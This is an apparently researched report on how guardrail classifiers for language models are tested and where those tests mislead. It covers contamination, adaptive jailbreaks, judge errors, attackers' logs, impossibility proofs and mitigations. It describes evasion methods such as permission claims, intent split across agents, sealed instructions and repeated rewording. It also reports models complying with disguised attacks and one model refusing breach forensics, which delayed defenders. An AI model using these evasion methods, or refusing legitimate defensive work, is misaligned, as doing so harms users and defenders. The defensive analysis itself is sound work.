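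By November, Anthropic had reduced the number of blocks by about 55% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The number of blocks alone can't confirm this, because it falls both when a classifier makes fewer false alarms and when it misses more attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before its release, but tests of the model don't measure how well the classifiers around it work.

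Cybersecurity requests blocked in Fable 5.2 go to Claude Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. A harmless user who triggers a false alarm may get a weaker answer instead of a refusal. False alarms therefore do less damage, so Anthropic can set a lower threshold for blocking. The older models then have to resist any harmful requests passed to them.

Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes another Anthropic safeguard, self-assessment, in which Claude evaluates the safety of a conversation right after responding. It has run since June on a large part of Claude's traffic and doesn't block anything by itself. On Fable 5, it identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%.

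The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so a disguise that fools both classifiers would not lower it. If the 1% applies to all traffic, a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false flags, though none would cause a refusal.

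## What guardrail tests measure and what they miss

A guardrail classifier can score well in a test and still miss many harmful requests in use. Its developers may have trained it on the test prompts, or the testers may have used attacks that weren't adapted to the classifier. Tests that include the model being protected usually use an automatic judge to decide whether each answer was harmful, and the judge can be wrong.

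### Familiar prompts

Developers and testers often use the same public collections of harmful prompts. If a classifier was trained on a question labeled "harmful", its correct verdict on that question is weak evidence of how it would classify a new one. Researchers call this overlap between training and test data "contamination".

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from published collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports that every guardrail did worse on the new prompts.

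The two sets have very different shares of harmless prompts, though. The published totals add up only if the public set includes 500 harmless conversations, about 38% of it. The new set has 135 prompts labelled harmful and only ten labelled harmless. A classifier that allowed everything would therefore score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, even if it had never seen any of the prompts. Recall is a fairer comparison. The recall figures below are calculated from the published accuracies. They are ranges because Young doesn't give separate results for the ten harmless prompts.

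| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy was 26 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, but its recall hardly changed, so the drop comes almost entirely from the new set's smaller share of harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard did detect harmful prompts less well in the new set, where it missed about two in three, compared with about one in ten in the public set.

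Some of those misses may not be mistakes. The new prompts include a plea for a late refund because the customer's grandmother had died, and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. Judging by the category counts, Young apparently expected a guardrail to block both. But the refund request would at most violate a shop's returns policy, and the answer to the chemicals question is ordinary safety advice. The margin of error on 145 prompts is already 8.2 points either way, without accounting for doubtful labels.

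Even with better labels, the study wouldn't show that contamination caused the decline. The public prompts tend to ask for something harmful outright, while many of the new ones present the request as business or research. On average, the guardrails allowed 87% of the business prompts and 74% of the research ones. The decline may have happened because the guardrails handle this style badly, as many classifiers did with Bassani and Sanchez's veiled wording. A test of contamination would need new prompts as blunt as the old ones. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination, but it shows that Qwen3Guard's score on public prompts poorly predicts how it handles professional-sounding ones.

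The tester's instructions to the classifier can also change its score. Young ran five of the guardrails with seven instruction templates each. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed within one percentage point, but the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Two other guardrails answered the prompt instead of labelling it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Young considers this a dangerous new kind of failure. In most systems, however, the user never sees the classifier's output, so the harm depends mainly on whether the software blocks or allows an unlabelled message.

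### Attacks that respond to the defence

A static test sends the same prepared prompts to every classifier. If a classifier blocks a request for "the cloudy yellow drink", the tester records a success for the defence and moves on. In an adaptive test, the tester revises the request and tries again. Adaptive tests are stronger because real users can also revise a request after a refusal.

An attack can adapt to some parts of a system and not others. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use fixed templates from those that revise prompts using the target model's responses, but an attacker who sees those responses may still know nothing about the classifier in front of the model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring that the simulated attacker know the defence and direct its search against the quantity the defence computes. The paper identifies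 the one defence for which its budget didn't allow this search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that security researchers usually assume attackers know the design, so that a test measures the defence's strength and not the attacker's limitations.

Feedback reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. A lock with four five-position wheels has 625 combinations. Someone who can feel each wheel click into place needs at most 20 tries, but someone who learns only whether the lock opens may need all 625. A classifier's score helps an attacker much as the click does, by showing which changes bring a prompt closer to passing, information that a plain refusal doesn't give. Operators therefore have a reason to hide scores from users, though testers may want to show them to red-teamers, as Brown and colleagues did.

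The number of attempts matters even when the user gets no useful feedback. If a classifier has 95% recall and each rewording of a request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 40% of the time, and at least one of fifty succeeds 92% of the time. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a classifier that recognises one wording of a request will often recognise a similar one. But recall measured on single prompts can still greatly overstate the protection against a persistent user.

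Attacks from different papers are hard to compare when they get different numbers of tries. *Fair ASR* (2026) reports that many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, so one attack may get far more tries than another. It proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target model. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, each attack gets between 5 and 80 variants or queries per run. A defence may look weaker against an attack with 80 tries only because that attack had more chances to succeed.

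Static tests are still useful because they cost little and a developer can repeat them exactly to check whether an update has made a classifier worse. Adaptive tests depend on the tester's skill and can miss weaknesses too. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for its two-stage cascade, but outside experts did.

### Errors by the automatic judge

A test of a whole guarded system can produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so researchers use software, called a judge, to label them. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a general-purpose language model given instructions. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful.

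A small flaw in a judge can create an apparent finding, as happened in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026). Niloy and Rahaman sent the same 250 harmful prompts to each of seven open models. The models had no separate classifier, so the results reflect the models' own refusals, but tests of guarded systems use similar judges.

One judge counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or was shorter than 50 characters, and as a success otherwise. The other judge, a language model, assessed the content of the answer.

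| Model | Phrase-list judge | Content judge, fully or partly harmful | Content judge, fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |

The phrase list made Llama 3.1 look much less safe than its predecessor, but the content judge found almost no difference. Most of the gap arose because the phrases on the list had straight apostrophes and Llama 3.1 often used curly ones. At least 49 of the 102 replies that the phrase list counted as successful attacks on Llama 3.1 were actually refusals. Without those 49, its attack success rate would have been 21.2%. The phrase list also counted many confused replies to encoded requests as successes, which may explain the rest of the gap.

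The phrase list gave a much lower rate than the content judge for Mistral, so the same judge can make one model look less safe and another safer.

The content judge is probably better, but Niloy and Rahaman haven't yet validated it against human labels, and they gave it only the first 500 characters of each answer. They also decided to count partly harmful answers after seeing the judge's results. Under that rule, requests in codes, altered spelling or other languages succeeded 62.3% of the time, but only 7.1% of the answers were fully harmful. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. Readers have good reason to dismiss the gap between the Llama models, but not to treat 17% or 18% as the true rate.

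*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 83.5% and a recall of 97.4%. Three general-purpose language models had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. In a set containing 100 harmful answers, the trained classifier would report about 117 successful jailbreaks, while the language model with the lowest recall would report six or seven.

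Gao recommends reporting a judge's precision and recall and correcting the success rate for precision. That correction removes false successes but doesn't restore the ones the judge missed. Correcting for both gives

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision ÷ recall

A judge's precision and recall must be measured on answers like those in the test, since both can change with the model and the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 answers to attacks on four open models, all of which one automatic judge had labelled harmful. People considered only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. (The paper apparently swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance.

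The sample doesn't show how accurate judges are in general, because it left out every answer that the first judge had labelled safe. Most of those were probably obvious refusals that any judge would label correctly. But the sample does contain the answers that a test with the first judge would have reported as successful attacks. Agreement between judges didn't guarantee a correct label, because they were nearly unanimous but wrong on some requests.

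Judge errors also accumulate over many attempts, as a classifier's false alarms do over the pieces of a long document. One attack tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it appeared to be the most successful attack but had the lowest success rate after correction for the judge's precision. The paper therefore recommends collecting several answers judged harmful for each request instead of stopping at the first.

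An answer correctly labelled "harmful" may not help anyone cause harm. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* assessed whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that only three of 40 answers that a widely used judge had labelled harmful met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

### Laboratory attacks and recorded misuse

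Test collections contain many ciphers, poems and elaborate role-plays. Real attackers' prompts were much plainer in *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of attackers' logs from August 2026 by Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos. The logs came from AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and Talos found no sophisticated encodings in them. Attackers usually just said they were allowed to do what they were asking for, often by claiming to own the equipment. Others described the work as a security competition or a search for bugs that a company would pay for.

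Some attackers did use split intent. One group divided its operation among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective, and described the tasks in neutral terms. Talos found little or no evidence that the models had resisted.

Refusals didn't always help. In one case, a user who claimed to be testing protection for a home network got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object only after providing the basic tools, which was too late to count as a timely warning by Pramod and colleagues' measure. Another attacker switched to an uncensored model after a refusal. In other cases, models required proof of authorisation before continuing.

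These logs are a biased sample. Hackers exposed them by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). People careful enough to disguise their requests may also be better at protecting their logs. Talos gives no overall counts of methods or refusals. It also doesn't separate the models' own refusals from guardrail classifiers' verdicts, so the logs can't provide a recall figure for either. Still, they suggest that a test made up mainly of ciphers and optimised strings would leave out much of what attackers try.

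A claim of permission also differs from a disguise because even a more capable classifier couldn't verify it from the text alone. An honest café owner and a liar could both write, "I own a licensed café, so please give me the lemonade recipe." To tell them apart, the operator needs other evidence, such as a verified account.

Such prompts are therefore hard to label in a test. If testers mark every claim of permission as harmful, they reward a classifier for blocking honest professionals. Many of Young's business and research prompts have this problem, although they resemble recorded misuse more closely than a cipher does. A fairer test would give the system evidence of whether each claim is true.

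False alarms can also hinder defenders during an attack. According to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*, the main cloud model used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, refused to analyse forensic data during a breach in July 2026, which delayed the response. A test that uses only everyday harmless questions wouldn't reveal this problem.

### What a test report should contain

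An overall score depends on the mix of test inputs. Suppose a classifier catches 98% of short, plain requests for lemonade, 30% of requests buried in long documents and 50% of those spread over a conversation. It would catch 86% of the requests in a test with 800 short requests, 100 long documents and 100 conversations, but only 59% in a test with equal numbers of each. A sound report therefore gives recall separately by input length, number of turns and type of disguise.

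A guardrail test should also give the false-positive rate at which recall was measured, with that rate preferably taken from real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues tried twelve families of published jailbreaks on several detectors that use a model's internal signals. The table shows how one detector performed when guarding Llama 2.

| Harmless prompts used to set the threshold | Intended false-positive rate | Actual rate on real users' prompts | Mean recall |
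|---|---|---|---|
| Curated instructions | 5% | 23.6% | 96.5% |
| Real users' prompts | 5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Real users' prompts | 1% | 1.4% | 12.5% |

All three rows describe the same detector, which has an average AUROC of 0.935. Neither the AUROC nor the 96.5% recall alone shows how little it detects at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The jailbreaks were all fixed prompts, so recall could be lower still against an attacker who adapts.

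Even the 57.0% is an average over very different attacks. The detector caught 96.3% of jailbreaks collected from the internet but only 3.4% of requests in Zulu. A slightly looser threshold would have raised recall on another attack family from 11.4% to 100%, and the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small change in threshold can therefore make a classifier that appears to stop hardly any of an attack appear to stop all of it.

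Improving recall for one disguise can also reduce it for others. This detector compares each prompt with a bank of reference examples. With Llama 3 as the guarded model, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 1,600 examples with ones that resembled a particular attack. Recall for that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average recall for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Testing only the targeted attack would not have revealed this decline.

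Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes a large test. Even if a classifier raises no false alarms, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless inputs to be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Tehabsim and colleagues used 500 prompts in each set from real users, too few to check the rates of around 0.1% or less that Anthropic aims for.

For long inputs, the report should include the length and where the harmful passage appears, since both affected recall in *LongGuard*. For conversations, it should include how many turns came before the first flag and whether the harm had already happened by then.

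The report should also say how much effort the attacks took. For this, *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per goal by the success rate:

cost per success = average effort per goal ÷ attack success rate

Suppose testers average 5 queries per goal against an unguarded model and succeed on half the goals, so each success takes 10 queries. With a classifier in place, they average 40 queries per goal and succeed on 20% of goals, so each success takes 200. That 20-fold increase may matter to an operator who can suspend an account after 50 blocked requests. But a few goals can remain easy even when the average is high, and the number of queries per success has no finite value if nobody succeeds.

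*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak by trying a pool of candidates. When no candidate works for a given model and subject, it reports a statistical minimum, such as "more than $14,200" with 95% confidence. That minimum assumes the attacker draws on similar candidates, so someone with a new idea might spend much less.

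## What impossibility proofs imply for defenders

Testing can find weaknesses in a guardrail classifier but cannot prove that it has none. Several papers argue mathematically that no guardrail can be perfect. They start from different assumptions and cover different kinds of guardrail, and none gives the number of attempts an attacker would need.

### Any finite set of rules

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them, and applies this to every type of AI system because they all rely on computation.

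The proof in Vassilev's 2025 preprint concerns a checker, a program that verifies proofs of the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a prompt that the policy blocks. The statement is true of some blocked prompts, because the policy blocks infinitely many prompts and only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer. A second program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and then output that prompt. This program is short, because writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits and the rest has a fixed length. For a large *n*, it would have fewer than *n* bits, yet it would output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so for a large *n* the checker never accepts such a proof, even when the statement is true.

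The proof goes wrong in its next step, when it moves from an unprovable statement to a prompt that evades the guardrails. The statement is about how far the prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful, and by the proof's own definition the policy already blocks the prompt. Suppose a policy blocks every message that contains the word "lemonade". It may be impossible to prove that a certain long message with that word has no shorter description, but a one-line filter still blocks the message and enforces the policy perfectly. The policy is poor because users can ask for lemonade in other words, but the proof doesn't address that problem.

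The preprint's version for real systems, which limit prompt length, has another problem. The searching program must include whatever decides which prompts the policy blocks. If that is a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the program is about 13 billion bits long. A prompt of a million tokens contains only about 32 million bits of text, and a program that prints it is hardly any longer. So for any *n* large enough to produce the contradiction, the statement is false for every prompt. Vassilev counts such cases as satisfying the theorem, but a checker makes no mistake when it doesn't confirm a false statement.

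Experience, such as the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found for Anthropic's two-stage cascade, is better evidence for the conclusion than the proof is.

### Judging what a text means or does

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes three arguments about filters that judge meaning. The first uses Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable.

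Suppose an assistant writes programs for a drinks machine that isn't allowed to make lemonade. A user asks for a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and makes lemonade if it finds one. The program breaks the rule only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is false. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) uses the same conjecture to explain why nobody can currently certify such a program as safe. A filter that refused every program it couldn't verify would also refuse many harmless ones.

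Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that when a language model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a policy that forbids "programs that would perform a harmful action". Every filter for that second policy therefore gets infinitely many outputs wrong.

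A filter can wrongly block infinitely many permitted outputs and still rarely make that mistake in use, because nearly all possible texts will never occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any tolerance, however small, some filter blocks all forbidden outputs and wrongly blocks permitted ones with a probability below that tolerance. Such a filter could allow only the outputs on a list of permitted texts, if the list covered almost everything the model is likely to write. They don't offer a general way to build such a filter.

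The theorem also doesn't apply to a model whose outputs have a maximum length, but a problem with a finite number of cases can still take too long to solve. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs do within a time limit must spend nearly the whole limit on some of them. Hard cases may be rare, though, unless someone sets out to create them. According to the paper's abstract, simulations with 2.2 million random programs show that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Similarly, as Amer and colleagues note, no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus, yet antivirus software is still worth running.

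Glukhov and colleagues' second argument covers outputs of limited length. If the guarded model can apply any reversible code that a user describes, any answer could be a forbidden one in disguise. The line about sand and pebbles might be a lemonade recipe or part of a fantasy novel. A filter that receives only the answer, with no information about which codes the user knows, must therefore allow everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model applies codes reliably, but two disguises made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate. The user also has to explain the code to the model, usually in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not apply to a filter that considers several sources of information together, such as inputs and outputs, which is how an exchange classifier works.

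The third argument is that a user can split a request across separate conversations and get past even a filter that judges every answer correctly. This doesn't prove that splitting always helps the user, who has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. For example, someone who asks for the letters of a lemonade recipe one at a time must already have the recipe.

### Filters that compute less than the guarded model

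A third approach comes from cryptography. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are sealed messages that a sender can create quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. If the guarded model can do that much computation and the filter can't, a sealed instruction can reach the model inside a prompt that looks ordinary to the filter. Under this assumption, they prove that for some language models, no filter significantly faster than the model can tell such prompts from harmless ones.

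The assumption about computing power is realistic for most guardrail classifiers. The claim that "there are language models" is the weaker point, because the proof uses a model built to find sealed instructions, open them and obey them. The revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) explains that one such model is enough for its purpose, which is to determine whether an outside body could build a filter that works for every model, including those it can't inspect. An operator still has to test a particular chatbot to find out whether it has this weakness.

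Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the results by suggesting that they should hold for any system that relies on filters. But a contrived construction can be an early warning of a practical attack. The 2025 paper cites a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that seemed purely theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

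The main theorem does not cover a filter as capable as the guarded model, but Ball and colleagues prove others that do. Two of these apply to any filter that runs in a practical amount of time, even one much more powerful than the model. Both assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, through either a secret key the two share or a public key anyone can use. These theorems would matter to an organisation that suspects sabotage of the model it deploys, but their assumption fits ordinary jailbreaks poorly, because nobody has built the model to help the attacker.

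Another theorem covers powerful filters that read both the prompt and the answer. It applies when determining whether an answer is harmful is too computationally hard for the filter. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They point out that output filters are trivial to build if harmful answers are as easy to recognise as a plainly written lemonade recipe.

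None of these theorems covers a filter that reads the guarded model's internal states. The table shows how far each argument extends, but its entries for internal states are partly inferences because Glukhov and colleagues left such filters out of their analysis.

| Argument | Filter as capable as the guarded model | Filter that reads internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Unprovable statements about blocked prompts (Vassilev) | Applies, but doesn't show that any prompt gets through | Same |
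| Behaviour of arbitrary programs (Glukhov and colleagues; Amer and colleagues) | Applies | Applies |
| Answers in an unknown code (Glukhov and colleagues) | Applies if the filter sees only the answer | Not covered |
| Permitted answers combined by the user (Glukhov and colleagues) | Applies if the filter judges each answer separately | Probably the same |
| Sealed instructions (Ball and colleagues) | Applies only if the model cooperates with the attacker | Not covered |
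| Harm that is too hard to compute (Ball and colleagues) | Applies | Not covered |

The cryptographic results thus favor activation probes, because a model has to decode a hidden instruction before it can follow it, and its internal states may then reveal the contents. The results don't rule out a good probe, but they also don't show that any particular probe is good. Kramár and colleagues' best probes still missed many attacks that Gemini had rewritten as narratives.

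### From existence to cost

Even a sound proof that some prompt defeats a guardrail doesn't establish how many attempts an attacker will need to find it. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 6,900 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

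Half of attackers would succeed within about 6,900 attempts. That takes 115 hours at one attempt a minute, but less than 12 minutes for software that makes ten attempts a second. A limit on requests per minute can therefore slow attackers down considerably without any change to the classifier.

If the operator blocks an account after 20 flagged attempts, and the classifier flags every failure, 6,900 attempts use up 345 accounts. Those accounts cost the attacker $345 at $1 each, or $17,250 if each requires a new verified identity that costs $50. The classifier still misses one attempt in 10,000 in both cases. If the classifier flags only half of the failed attempts because the guarded model refuses the rest, the attacker needs about half as many accounts.

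Account limits can also hurt harmless users. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 20,000 harmless messages will get about 20 false flags. An operator who counts flags over the whole life of an account would eventually block its most active long-term customers, so counting them over a week or a month is better.

The defender's odds are better against a single attacker. If 1,000 people each make 20 attempts before losing their accounts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. Anyone who succeeds can publish the prompt, after which attempts are no longer independent and the next user may succeed on the first try.

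Rare successes can still be expensive. If α is the share of uses by attackers, σ the chance that such a use gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the minimum loss from that output, Amer and colleagues show that

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in 10,000 succeeds, and each success causes $1 million of damage, the expected loss is one cent per use, or $10 million over a billion uses. A low average error on ordinary traffic doesn't reduce this figure, because ordinary users aren't trying to find the failures.

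For these reasons, Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and type of attacker, instead of requiring that a system "never" produce some kind of harmful text. They also warn that extra blocking is not automatically safe, since a filter may withhold a warning or remedy that somebody needs.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring protection by how much time an attacker must spend. In their main test, red-teamers keep working after an attempt that would have got their account banned, but the testers add a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines the size of the penalty. The developer then compares the total with how long novices would be willing to spend on causing harm. This separates the contribution of account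 bans from that of the classifier. The design is for a hypothetical developer, so it has no results from actual use.

### Finding and repairing weaknesses

According to NIST, Vassilev recommends that defenders red-team constantly, update their guardrails continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. This is good advice even if the proof fails, because it assumes only that the guardrail has some undiscovered weaknesses.

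Red-teaming has to continue because every update can introduce new errors. When Tehabsim and colleagues adapted a detector to one attack, its average recall on the other attacks fell. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of 1Password, recommends building red-teaming into the release process, so that each change to a model, prompt or agent automatically triggers a set of test attacks.

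Once a defender knows about a jailbreak, repairing the classifier may take only a few examples. *Rapid Response (2024)* tested several ways of doing this and found that fine-tuning a guardrail classifier substantially reduced the success of attacks, both of the kinds in the examples and of other kinds, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. An important part of the method is proliferation, in which a language model generates many variants of each known jailbreak as extra training data. If someone found a poem that reliably produced lemonade recipes, the developer could generate hundreds of similar poems and train the classifier on those too. Attacks developed since these experiments may be harder to generalise from.

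Patching doesn't stop a jailbreak the defender hasn't discovered. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the developer retrains the guarded model and its classifiers every 24 hours. A jailbreak that takes 115 hours to find would work for perhaps a day after someone posts it online, but for months if its finder keeps it secret and the classifiers never flag it.

Bug bounties pay people to report weaknesses, and Anthropic's programme uncovered serious ones in its classifiers. But developers have to compete with other buyers. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. They define a novice as having less than $30,000 available, so bids might go roughly that high. Such purchases could encourage people to produce more jailbreaks for sale.

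### Verified access

An operator can check a café's licence when the café opens an account, then allow that account to get lemonade recipes. In the expected-loss formula, verification reduces α, the share of uses by attackers, and makes blocked accounts harder to replace.

Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos shows that such an arrangement is practical, but not how much misuse it prevents. Verified accounts also become targets, because a thief who takes over the café's account gets the recipe too. The operator therefore still needs to monitor verified users at the account level, though it can set a more tolerant threshold for them.

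Glukhov and colleagues would apply the same principle to everything a model reads and every tool it can use. Under their access controls, the system distinguishes trusted users and sources from untrusted ones and contains potentially malicious material. A web page could then supply facts about lemons without gaining control over the drinks machine. To do this, the system needs to know where the text came from, which is often easier to establish than what it means.

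### Limits on what the guarded model can do

Restricting a program's actions can provide certainty that filtering its text can't. No filter can always tell from a program's text whether it will make lemonade. But a monitor between the program and the drinks machine can refuse the command "dispense lemonade", whatever the program does first. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be perfect if the operator specifies the harmful actions exactly and the monitor can see and stop every action.

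Those conditions are hard to meet. If the machine can dispense lemon juice, sugar and water separately, a user can make lemonade without the forbidden command. The operator could forbid putting all three in the same cup, and the monitor could enforce that rule by tracking earlier commands. But someone has to think of the rule, and the user could still fill three cups and mix them by hand.

The guarantee also disappears when the harmful action is delivering a text. A controller that may send any email except one containing a lemonade recipe has to recognise the recipe, which is the classifier's original problem. A rule about recipients is much easier to enforce. If an assistant can send email only to addresses that a manager has approved, and can't change the list, a disguised request can't make it send the recipe to anyone else.

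Operators can similarly restrict text by allowing only prompts and answers they have approved in advance. A kiosk with 50 fixed answers about lemons will never reveal a recipe that isn't among them, but Glukhov and colleagues note that a model restricted this way is little more than a large lookup table.

A more flexible option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, since Vassilev's argument applies only to systems that contain the information they are supposed to protect. But developers train language models on much of the internet, and according to Quanta Magazine, it is difficult to remove every dangerous idea from that material. Even a model that had never seen a lemonade recipe might work one out from general knowledge of cooking, or find one through a web search. The operator would therefore have to restrict the model's tools as well as its training data.
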